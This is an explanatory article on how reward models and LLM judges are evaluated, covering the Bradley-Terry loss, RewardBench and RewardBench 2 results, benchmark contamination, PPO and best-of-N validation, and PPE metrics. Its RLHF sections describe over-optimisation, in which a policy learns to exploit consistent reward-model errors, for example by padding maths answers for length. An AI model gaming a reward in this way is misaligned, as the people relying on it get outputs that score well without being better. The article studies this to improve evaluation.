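# How to evaluate reward models and autoraters across task types

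## What reward models and autoraters do, and what can be measured about them

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. An autorater is any model that rates or compares outputs in place of a human. When a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) does this from written instructions, researchers also call it an LLM judge. Developers use reward models and autoraters to train language models, to pick the best of several answers, and to work out which of two models is better.

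Reward models and autoraters exist because the alternatives are poor. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Older automatic metrics, such as counting the words a translation shares with a reference translation, are cheap but become unreliable when many different answers could be good. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LLM judges as a third option, since a language model can follow a rater's instructions much faster than a person can. Developers now use these judges' verdicts to compare models, set training rewards and filter synthetic training data.

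### How a reward model learns from comparisons

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and make it output a single number instead of the next word. They then train it on pairs. Each pair holds one prompt and two responses, and a person or an automatic check has already chosen one response over the other. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *REWARDBENCH 2*, give the standard formulation, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking things from paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into a probability that a rater chooses the first response:

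$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,\,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right)$$

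Suppose two answers to "Why is the sky blue?" score 2.0 and 1.0. The gap is 1, so the model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.31 if the rater chose the second. In the second case, training moves the scores closer together and eventually reverses their order. In the first case, widening the gap from 1 to 3 lowers the loss to 0.05, and widening it further can reduce the loss only slightly.

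The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The loss also does not make a 2.0 on one prompt comparable with a 2.0 on another.

### Prompted and fine-tuned autoraters

A prompted autorater needs no training of its own. The user gives it instructions, the response to judge, and any other material it needs, such as a rubric, a source document, or a reference answer, and it returns a verdict. Changing what it judges takes a new prompt, whereas a conventional reward model has one notion of quality built into its weights.

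Fine-tuned autoraters lie in between. In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called FLAMe on human judgements from 102 rating tasks. They say it differs from reward models in two ways. FLAMe learns from many task types, whereas reward models learn mostly from pairwise preferences. A user can also ask FLAMe about one aspect of a response, such as safety, while reward models are meant to capture overall preference.

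The line between reward models and autoraters is not sharp. *GRAM* (2025) describes generative reward models, which keep the language model's ability to write text. The model reads a prompt with two responses and predicts a label for the better one, and the probability of that label serves as a score between 0 and 1. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts the field into LLM judges, scalar reward models and generative reward models. Benchmarks often test several kinds side by side. In *JudgeBench* (2024), an LLM judge compares two responses directly, while a reward model scores each one separately and the response with the higher score counts as its choice. Some newer judges also gather evidence before they decide, by running code or looking up a source. The survey by You and colleagues treats these as a separate class.

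### Four forms of judging task

In pairwise choice, the autorater compares two responses and picks one. For example, if asked which of two packing lists for a winter week in Norway is more helpful, it should pick the one that includes gloves. In rating on a scale, it grades a single response. For example, it might give 2 out of 5 for coherence to a summary that jumps back and forth.

In yes/no classification, an autorater judges whether a response has some property. Vu and colleagues give an example where the property is whether a news article supports everything in a summary of it. The article is about a council's plan to sell a Henry Moore sculpture, and the summary describes a woman "sitting on a concrete plinth". The correct answer is no, because the article never mentions a plinth.

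The remaining form is checking a response against a reference answer. If the reference is 3/4 and the response ends with 0.75, the verdict should be "correct". A few lines of code can often do this, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats such rule-based checks as an alternative to learned reward models. This is harder to do in code when the answer is spread through a paragraph. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to compare whole responses with the known solution for one set of maths problems.

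A judge can find the best of ten responses by comparing every pair, which takes 45 comparisons, or by rating each response from 1 to 5, which takes ten calls. Zhou and colleagues found that ties at the top were much more common with ratings. The form of judging also affects the quality of the verdicts. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) prompted ten language models in four ways: for a score from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", for a yes or no to whether the response was good, and for a comparison with a fixed response from GPT-4. They then ranked 63 systems by the results and compared each ranking with one based on human votes. The form of judging mattered nearly as much as the choice of model. Comparison, which many researchers recommend, did worse than the numerical and five-label ratings for every model except GPT-4o. A quality score therefore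 applies to a specific combination of model, prompt and form of judging, and may change if any of them does.

### Three uses and their different demands

**RLHF.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model in training (the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is

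$$\text{average reward} - \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting policy})$$

where the KL term measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from where they began and $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting. This is a hard life for a reward model. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike anything in the preference data, and any consistent error in the scores becomes something for the policy to learn. Past some point a higher score goes with worse quality, which researchers call over-optimisation. The scores must also lie far enough apart on the policy's own outputs for it to learn at a useful speed, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove.

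**Best-of-N sampling** involves no training. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the user keeps the one the reward model scores highest. One bad response with an inflated score can be chosen over a good one, and a larger N gives more chances for this to happen. The order of the bad responses doesn't matter as long as a good response scores highest.

Zhou and colleagues measure the benefit against the model's default answer, the one it gives when it always takes the most probable next word:

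$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{default}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{default}}}$$

Each $p$ is average performance, and the oracle is a hypothetical judge that always picks the best available response. If the default answers are right 60% of the time, the oracle's picks 80% and the judge's picks 65%, then $h$ is 0.25. A negative $h$ means the user would have done better without the judge. Four of the ten judges tested had a negative $h$.

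Their comparison of two sizes of one judge, Skywork-Critic, shows how benchmark scores can be misleading here. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions were only about four points apart on RewardBench, a popular reward model benchmark, yet their $h$ values were 0.039 and 0.177. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because RewardBench pairs responses from different models, so a judge can use formatting or style to identify the better one. In best-of-N sampling, all the candidates come from the same model, so those cues are mostly absent.

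**Evaluating models.** When a judge is used to decide which of two models is better, the number of errors it makes matters less than whether they favour one model. Gera and colleagues make this point in general terms. As an invented example, suppose model X gives the better answer on 55 prompts out of 100 and model Y on the other 45. One judge is right 90% of the time, but all ten of its errors favour Y, so it reports 55 wins for Y and names the wrong winner. A second judge is less accurate on single answers, at 80%, but its errors fall at random. On average it credits X with 53 wins (44 of its 55 real ones, plus 9 of Y's by mistake), so it will name the right winner given enough prompts.

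### The measures

Ranking accuracy is the share of test items on which the best response receives the highest score. It is only meaningful relative to the accuracy of random guessing, which is 50% when each item has two responses. Malik and colleagues mostly use items with one right response among four, where guessing gets 25%, so 60% on their test is a much better result than 60% on pairs.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, from -1 (exactly opposite) to 1. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves and measures how close they come to a straight line, while Spearman correlation uses only their rank order. If humans score four models 10, 20, 30 and 40 and an autorater scores them 1, 2, 3 and 50, the Spearman correlation is 1, because the order is the same, but the Pearson correlation is 0.80. Neither would change if the autorater gave every model 20 extra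 points. Both also depend on which models are compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on judging search engines, points out that adding systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart.

Cohen's kappa is for verdicts that fall into categories. It takes the observed agreement between two raters, $p_o$, and corrects for the agreement $p_e$ that they would reach by chance:

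$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose a human and an autorater each approve 90 of 100 responses and agree on 86. Two raters who each approve 90% at random would agree on about 82 (81 joint approvals and 1 joint rejection), so kappa is only 0.22 despite the 86% agreement. For this reason, *Judging the Judges* (2024) recommends reporting Scott's π, which is closely related to kappa, alongside percentage agreement.

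The same judge can score very differently on these measures. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous responses. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts had a kappa of 0.27 with the human votes, but the ranking of the nine competing systems based on those verdicts had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking. Much of the disagreement on single comparisons evidently cancelled out in the totals.

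The same data show the difference between reliability, the consistency of ratings, and validity, whether the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Han and Kim gave each judge about 500 of the comparisons three times. GPT-6 Luna was fairly reliable, reaching the same outcome all three times on 81% of them, but its agreement with the human votes was barely above chance (kappa 0.05). Repeating a judgement cannot reveal low validity, because a judge can be consistently wrong. Low agreement with the votes does not prove that a judge is wrong, since each comparison had only one user's vote, and Han and Kim caution that closer agreement with Arena voters does not make a verdict more correct. Any claim of validity therefore has to specify what the ratings are meant to measure.

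### Two autoraters with the same average

Suppose two autoraters are tested on four suites of pairwise items, covering summaries, chat, code and maths. Autorater A has a ranking accuracy of 90% on the first three suites and 50% on maths. Autorater B has 80% on all four, so both average 80%.

A is clearly better for choosing among summaries, where it makes half as many errors as B, but on maths it does no better than chance. For a mixture of tasks, the better choice depends on how much of the work is maths. If a share $w$ is maths and the rest is spread over the other suites, A's expected accuracy is $90 - 40w$, which beats B's 80 as long as maths makes up less than a quarter of the work. A and B tie on the plain average because it gives each suite a weight of one quarter, but there is no reason to expect anyone's actual work to be divided that way.

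RLHF on all four kinds of task favours B, I would say if forced to choose from these numbers alone.

A's maths scores don't show which answer is better, and if they rise with something irrelevant, such as length, the policy will learn to write long maths answers. A team that knew about the weakness could still use A for the other three tasks and check maths answers against references. Even the four separate scores are not enough if B is used to compare models, because its errors might all favour one company's models.

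Real scores show the same pattern. On the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 and the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B both average 76.5, but Claude scores almost nine points higher on factuality and seven points lower on safety.

Researchers mostly offer three kinds of evidence that an autorater is useful in general, and not only on one test: good results on many held-out task suites (tasks whose data played no part in training the autorater), agreement with human judgements, and robustness, meaning that verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant to quality changes, such as the order of the responses or their wording. Gathering any of these takes fewer resources than the direct test, which is to use the autorater for training or selection and then measure how good the resulting outputs are. Where researchers have also run the direct test, they can check how well the other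 evidence predicted its result.

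## RewardBench and RewardBench 2: how far one average score predicts use

Malik and colleagues tested how well the average score on their own benchmark, RewardBench 2, predicts reward models' performance when used to pick the best of 16 answers and to train policies. The score predicted best-of-16 results well but training results poorly. What an average can predict depends on what goes into it, and much of RewardBench 2's design responds to problems with the original RewardBench.

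### The first RewardBench

Developers used to test reward models mostly on preference data left over from earlier training projects. Human raters disagree so often in this data that accuracy tops out at 60 to 70%. To get round this, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs in which one response is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other. It measures how often a reward model scores the better response higher.

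The 2,985 prompts fall into four categories:

- Chat (358 prompts) has mostly easy pairs, such as an answer from GPT-4 Turbo against one from the much weaker Alpaca 7B.
- Chat Hard (456) has trick questions, and rejected responses that look good but answer a slightly different prompt.
- Safety (740) tests whether the reward model prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous, and an answer when a harmless request merely contains an alarming word.
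- Reasoning (1,431) has 447 maths pairs and 984 coding pairs in six programming languages.

Each category counts equally in the final score, and maths and code count equally within Reasoning. One Chat item therefore moves the score five and a half times as much as one coding item. The original score also included some older preference test sets at half weight.

Scores on RewardBench rose quickly. In March 2024, the launch announcement from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), *RewardBench*, ranked Starling-RM-34B first. The paper's table lists that model at 81.4 and a newer one, ArmoRM, in first place at 89.0. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) list INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B at 95.1 and their own best model at 97.8.

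They doubt that the rise in scores meant much. Across 31 open reward models, going from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably bring better results on newer benchmarks, and they cite studies in which higher scores went with worse downstream performance. Sixteen of the top 20 models also shared a base model or had learned from very similar data, so the leaderboard was largely comparing similar models. Researchers still use RewardBench, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* reports results on it in November 2026.

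### Overlap with training data

Some of the top models had also been trained on part of the test. Nathan Lambert, the benchmark's first author, posted the evidence online as natolambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. Skywork, a Chinese AI company, had published 80,000 preference pairs that developers used to train several leading reward models. Lambert searched them for runs of at least seven words that also appear in RewardBench prompts and found 673 matches, 233 of them in the maths subset. These matches cover up to 23% of the benchmark and up to half of its maths prompts, but the true shares could be somewhat lower because the script lists a prompt once for each source in the Skywork dataset that it matches.

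The prompts seem to have been copied by accident. Part of the Skywork data came from Magpie, a method that gives a language model an empty chat template and has it generate the user's message. The model was Llama 3.1 405B, and Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained it on some of these prompts, which it then reproduced. Malik's similar list for HelpSteer2, another popular dataset, has only 65 rows.

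The overlap can't explain all of the high scores. Skywork released a second version of the data without 4,957 of the pairs, and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on that version still ranked first on RewardBench when the model was released. But a filter that looks for shared runs of words will miss paraphrased questions, so some overlap may remain.

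Wang (2025) argues in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* that any benchmark with public test data has this problem. To look for signs of it in Skywork's newer models, Wang used 154 knowledge questions from another benchmark, JudgeBench, which tell the model to repeat its answer letter five times ("KKKKK"). Wang deleted that instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the responses, which should not change which response is correct. Four Skywork models lost about five points. The company's best model, which scored 97.8 on RewardBench, lost 13.6. This drop suggests that the model had learned the benchmark's format along with the skill, though Wang does not treat it as proof of contamination.

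### How RewardBench 2 works

Malik and colleagues, who include several of RewardBench's authors, published RewardBench 2 in 2025 (the ICLR conference lists the paper as *RewardEval*). It has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are messages that people sent to chatbots and agreed to share, and that had not appeared in any public dataset. The team checked the prompts against twenty common tests of language models and found no overlap. This makes contamination less likely and the later validation fairer. If a reward model benchmark borrows prompts from a maths test, a good score on both may only reflect familiarity with those prompts.

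In five of the six domains, each item has one right response and three wrong ones.

In factuality items, the correct choice is the response without false statements. One rejected answer about cricket describes a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes. Items were kept only if GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 agreed on which response was accurate, which removed roughly 30% of them. Some of the errors are natural, and others come from models instructed to insert them. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect.

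Precise Instruction Following adds a condition that a program can check, such as answering without the letter u. All four responses come from the same language model, so that the one that meets the condition isn't also better or worse written than the rest. Math items range from school geometry to university calculus, and the authors checked each one by hand. In Focus, the wrong responses stray from the question. For example, when a user asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the wrong responses discuss its environmental effects or changes in public opinion.

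Each safety item in RewardBench 2 pairs one response that at least partly declines a request with three that wrongly comply. A reward model that favors refusals regardless of the request would score well on these items, whereas the first RewardBench tested for that bias with 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words.

The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one must be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.4, "violet" 1.0 and "brown" 0.6. It meets the first condition because brown scores lowest, but fails the second because violet is only 0.4 above brown while red is 2.0 above violet. A policy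 in RLHF would gain much more by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet, so it would mostly learn to say "red".

RewardBench 2's final score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. Getting ten more items right raises the final score by about one point in Precise Instruction Following and by a third of a point in Focus.

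### What the average hides

The results for four of the leading models show how much models with similar averages can differ. Skywork-Reward-V2 and QRM-Gemma are conventional reward models, while LMUnit and Gemini 2.5 Pro are language models acting as judges.

| Domain (prompts) | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality (475) | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 78.5 |
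| Precise Instruction Following (160) | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 37.2 |
| Math (183) | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 70.0 |
| Safety (450) | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 95.8 |
| Focus (495) | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 95.4 |
| Ties (102) | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.2 |
| Average | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.7 |

Gemini ranks third of the four on average but is the obvious choice for maths, where it leads by 12 points. It is also the worst of the four at detecting off-topic responses. QRM-Gemma averages 76.7 but scores only 37.2 on Precise Instruction Following, where random guessing would score 25.

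Skywork leads LMUnit by two points almost entirely because it got about 19 more prompts right in Precise Instruction Following. The differences in the other five domains nearly cancel out. Anyone who doesn't care about conditions like avoiding the letter u therefore has little reason to prefer Skywork. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert similarly advises choosing by the dimensions that matter to you, since no single score suits everyone.

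### Why scores fell by about 20 points

Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Harder questions are one reason, but the new format would have lowered the scores even without them. Take a reward model that gets 90% of pairs right. It now has to put the right response above three rivals, and if its errors were independent it would manage this with probability

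$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

This is a drop of 17 points with no change in difficulty.

Real errors are not independent, because all three comparisons use the same correct response. If the reward model scores that response too low, it will probably rank several wrong responses above it. The wrong responses can also share a mistake. In one Math item, the task is to classify a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and all three wrong responses call it obtuse. A reward model that can't tell an obtuse triangle from an acute one may well prefer all three to the correct response.

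Multiplying pair accuracies can give a very wrong estimate. A random scorer gets each pair right half the time, so multiplying across the three pairs gives 12.5%, but it picks the right response out of four 25% of the time. A reward model that gets 90% of pairs right could pick the right response anywhere from 70% of the time, if no item contains two errors, to 90%, if errors always come in threes. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of the same width, the figure is about 78%, and the format would lower the score by 12 points instead of 17.

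Real models give a rough check. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, tested several prompted judges on both benchmarks, leaving out Ties.

| Judge | RewardBench | That score cubed | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 55.9 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.7 | 72.1 | 68.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 86.0 | 76.5 |

The last row uses Liu and colleagues' scores and includes Ties. For Qwen3-8B, the format could explain the whole drop, although the cube probably exaggerates its effect. For INF-ORM, it explains at most half. The rest must come from harder material or from how closely developers had fitted their models to the first benchmark. Malik and colleagues suspect that such fitting contributed, because scores on the two benchmarks correlated less strongly for other developers' models than for models they trained themselves.

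### Scores in 2026

As of September 2025, the last model added to Ai2's public *reward-bench* leaderboard was Databricks' PGRM, with an average of 80.0. Papers have since reported higher scores, but these aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues report 86.5 for an experimental model. Yue and colleagues report 86.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a special set of instructions, in an average that leaves out Ties. The Skywork model averages 87.1 over the same five domains.

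Other papers change the task itself. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the maths and safety items and splits each four-way item into three separate pairs, so random guessing again scores 50%. Scores can differ even between papers that use the same format. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists RRM-32B at 70.1, while Yue and colleagues list it at 60.2. Their average leaves out Ties, but that can't explain the whole gap, because a perfect Ties score would only raise 60.2 to 66.9.

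The prompt may partly explain a judge's score. Yue and colleagues took 100 sample items from each domain, had a language model write general instructions for judging that domain, and tested the judge on the remaining items. With these instructions and no further training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 68.3 to 86.8, and its Safety score rose from 68 to 96. It is plausible that DeepSeek could already tell the responses apart and that the instructions mostly specified which requests a model should refuse under the benchmark's scoring. If so, the higher score is weaker evidence of general ability. Precise Instruction Following rose from 45 to 76, but only 60 items remained for testing.

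### Choosing the best of 16 answers

In their first validation experiment, Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which is an Ai2 model trained on example conversations but not yet on preferences. The policy generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, which cover maths (GSM8K and MATH), code (HumanEval+), following instructions (IFEval), chat (AlpacaEval 2), reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) and trivia (PopQA). For each prompt, each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest, and the researchers graded the selected answers as if they were the policy's only ones.

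The average RewardBench 2 score had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result over the seven tests. Among the domains, Factuality had the highest correlation. The Math score predicted results on maths and code particularly well, so the separate domain scores can help a user with a specific task in mind. Focus and Ties were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests rewards the skills these two domains measure.

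The correlation is strong, but it was measured under favourable conditions. RewardBench 2 reports that with the better policies tried first, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, too many of the 16 answers were right. The choice of answer then made little difference, and results on the seven tests stopped correlating even with each other. Switching to a weaker policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, made sense because an experiment about choosing needs answers that differ in quality. But most people who use best-of-N sampling today have much stronger policies. For them, the benchmark is likely to predict less on easy tasks, though it may predict about as well as it did here on tasks their policy often gets wrong.

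The 113 models also ranged from very bad to very good, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The benchmark can easily rank two similar models in the wrong order. One reward model scored 67.1 on the benchmark and 50.0 on the seven tests, while another scored 55.5 on the benchmark and 51.5 on the tests.

### Training policies with PPO

The second experiment used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RLHF algorithm. The policy was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 over nine tests before PPO. For comparison, Ai2 had trained the same policy with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses preference pairs directly and needs no reward model, and reached 60.3.

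Nine of the reward models shared the policy's lineage (they were built from Tulu 3 8B SFT or a model made from it) and were trained on preference data with prompts like those in the PPO training. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies they trained all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, about as good as the DPO model. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine, so above some minimum, a higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit.

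A reward model still needs a minimum score, though. Three more reward models were deliberately trained on flipped preferences and scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1. The policies trained with them scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, so the worst reward model seriously harmed its policy.

The remaining five had some of the best benchmark scores but disappointing PPO results. Three were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The other two started from the right base model but were trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from the PPO prompts. The following five runs allow a cleaner comparison because their reward models were all trained with the same learning rate and for one pass through the data.

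| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models in the first two rows differ only in the model they were trained from. The Llama version is better on the benchmark and at choosing among 16 answers, but it improved the policy by only 0.4 points, against 6.3 for the Tulu version. This gap appeared even though Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both come from the same Llama base model. It remained after changes to the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

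These runs show how a correlation can mislead. Over all 17, the published scores give a Pearson correlation of about 0.7 between RewardBench 2 and the PPO result, but without the three spoiled models it is about -0.7. Other benchmarks would not have helped, since the three Llama-based models also had the highest scores of the 17 on the first RewardBench.

Nobody has fully explained the effect of lineage. The Llama-based reward models were the best at ranking the starting policy's own answers, so they could judge its writing. The problem presumably starts when training changes the policy. One clue is that reward models favour text from their own base model. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and each family of reward models ranked answers from related language models higher than the other families did. A Llama-based reward model might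 therefore push a Tulu policy towards Llama-like answers instead of better ones, but Malik and colleagues did not test this.

The finding also rests on a single policy. The experiments used only reward models with the same tokenizer as Tulu, because mixing tokenizers is hard to implement, and this excluded more distantly related models such as Qwen. Results in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) hint that the penalty is not always so large. They include PPO runs that trained the same policies with two reward models, one built from InternLM2 and one from Llama 3.1. At most one of the two can share a policy's lineage, yet average results differed by only 0.1 points for one policy and 1.2 for another. This is weak evidence, because both reward models may have been mismatched.

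Malik and colleagues report each reward model's result at the best checkpoint, the best version of the policy saved at any point in training. This may also flatter some reward models, because one that helps at first and then does harm can still look fine. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives an example. The policy trained with a specially trained judge reached a peak quality rating of 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with an untrained judge was at 542. Although the trained judge produced the higher peak, a team that can't measure true quality during training and doesn't know when to stop might be better off with the untrained one.

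### Copying the recipe

Malik and colleagues conclude that for RLHF, developers should reuse a top model's recipe rather than its checkpoint, which means training a new reward model from the policy's own base model with the data and settings that produced the high-scoring one. For best-of-N sampling, they consider it reasonable to choose an existing reward model by its score.

The first two rows of the PPO table directly support this advice. Both reward models use the same training recipe but different base models, and the one whose base model matched the policy did much better in PPO training despite its lower benchmark score.

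A decent recipe may do as well as the top model's, since nine matched reward models with very different scores produced almost equally good policies. A recipe's score also depends heavily on the base model. With the best settings for each model, the combined Tulu and Skywork data gave 68.2 on Tulu 3 8B SFT, 72.8 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 73.3 on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so comparing recipes on a leaderboard partly means comparing base models. The prompts matter too, as the Skywork-only models show, so a developer should make sure the preference data covers the kind of prompts the policy will train on.

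Following the advice takes more work than downloading a model and is sometimes impossible. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the results table of the RewardBench 2 paper. Its developers have described how they selected its 26 million preference pairs, but when Wang checked in July 2025, they had not released the data and had no plans to.

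## Preference Proxy Evaluations: checking benchmark metrics against models trained with each reward model

Malik and colleagues graded their trained policies with automatic tests of maths, code and similar skills. But developers usually want a policy that people prefer, and the direct way to check that is to ask people. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one policy with each of nine reward models, had Chatbot Arena users vote on the resulting policies, and worked out which benchmark metrics would have predicted the votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), was the first with metrics tested against human votes on the trained policies.

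Ranking accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best. RewardBench scores pointed the wrong way.

### Two kinds of test data

PPE's first part contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a user's vote for one of two answers or for a tie. The answers come from 20 leading models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and just over half of the prompts are in English. Frick and colleagues chose models that had already been trained with some form of RLHF because they expected those models' answers to be harder for reward models to tell apart.

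The second part has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and a program can check whether each response is correct. The prompts come from five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (coding) and IFEval (following instructions). All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, either Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-4o mini. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that a model got right or wrong every time, since these can't show whether a reward model prefers correct responses to incorrect ones. They also dropped most prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct.

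The votes reflect whatever people like, including style, while the second part covers only correctness. Neither part uses an LLM judge for its labels. The wrong responses contain mistakes that models made on their own, not errors inserted deliberately, and a reward model has to score the same mistakes in training.

### Accuracy, rank correlation and AUC

The simplest metric is ranking accuracy on the user votes, excluding ties. Scores are low, as they are on older human preference data. The best reward model in the 2024 results, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%, and the best LLM judge, an ensemble of several models, reached 68.6%.

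The same comparisons can also be used to rank the 20 models. Each comparison records which two models wrote the answers, so every model's win rate can be calculated from the reward model's preferences and again from the human votes. The Spearman correlation between the two resulting rankings measures how closely the reward model's ranking matches the human one.

These two metrics can put the same model at opposite ends of the ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy of the 14 reward models on single comparisons (56.6%) but the highest Spearman correlation (0.95). Its errors evidently cancelled out in the totals, as Claude Haiku 4.5's did in Han and Kim's data.

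For the checkable answers, Frick and colleagues also compute the area under the ROC curve (AUC). A reward model can serve as a correctness test by accepting every response that scores above some threshold. Lowering the threshold accepts more of the correct responses but also more of the wrong ones. The ROC curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of wrong responses accepted as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a random correct response scores above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reward model scores 1.

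Suppose two correct responses score 1.0 and 0.1, and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0. The correct response scores higher in three of the four correct–wrong pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Raw scores on different prompts are not comparable, so Frick and colleagues first rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1.

### Best-of-K curves

A best-of-K curve shows how best-of-N sampling changes as the number of candidates grows (K is the paper's letter for N). For each K from 1 to 32, one draws K of the 32 responses at random, keeps the one with the highest score and checks whether it is correct. The curve plots the average result:

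$$\text{accuracy at } K = \mathbb{E}_{S_K}\left[\,g\left(\arg\max_{y \in S_K} r(x,y)\right)\right]$$

Here $S_K$ is the random draw, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $g$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. At K = 1 there is only one response to choose, so the curve starts at the accuracy of the model that wrote the responses. A useful reward model raises the curve towards its upper limit, the probability that at least one of the K responses is correct.

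A curve that climbs and then falls reveals over-optimisation. Suppose 16 of the 32 responses to a prompt are right, and the reward model ranks them perfectly except that one wrong response gets the highest score of all. With few candidates, that response is rarely in the draw:

| K | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking a correct response | 50% | 73% | 84% | 75% | 50% | 0% |

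At K = 32, the bad response is always among the candidates, and the reward model always scores it highest. Yet this model orders 94% of the correct–wrong pairs correctly, so its pairwise accuracy barely reflects the failure.

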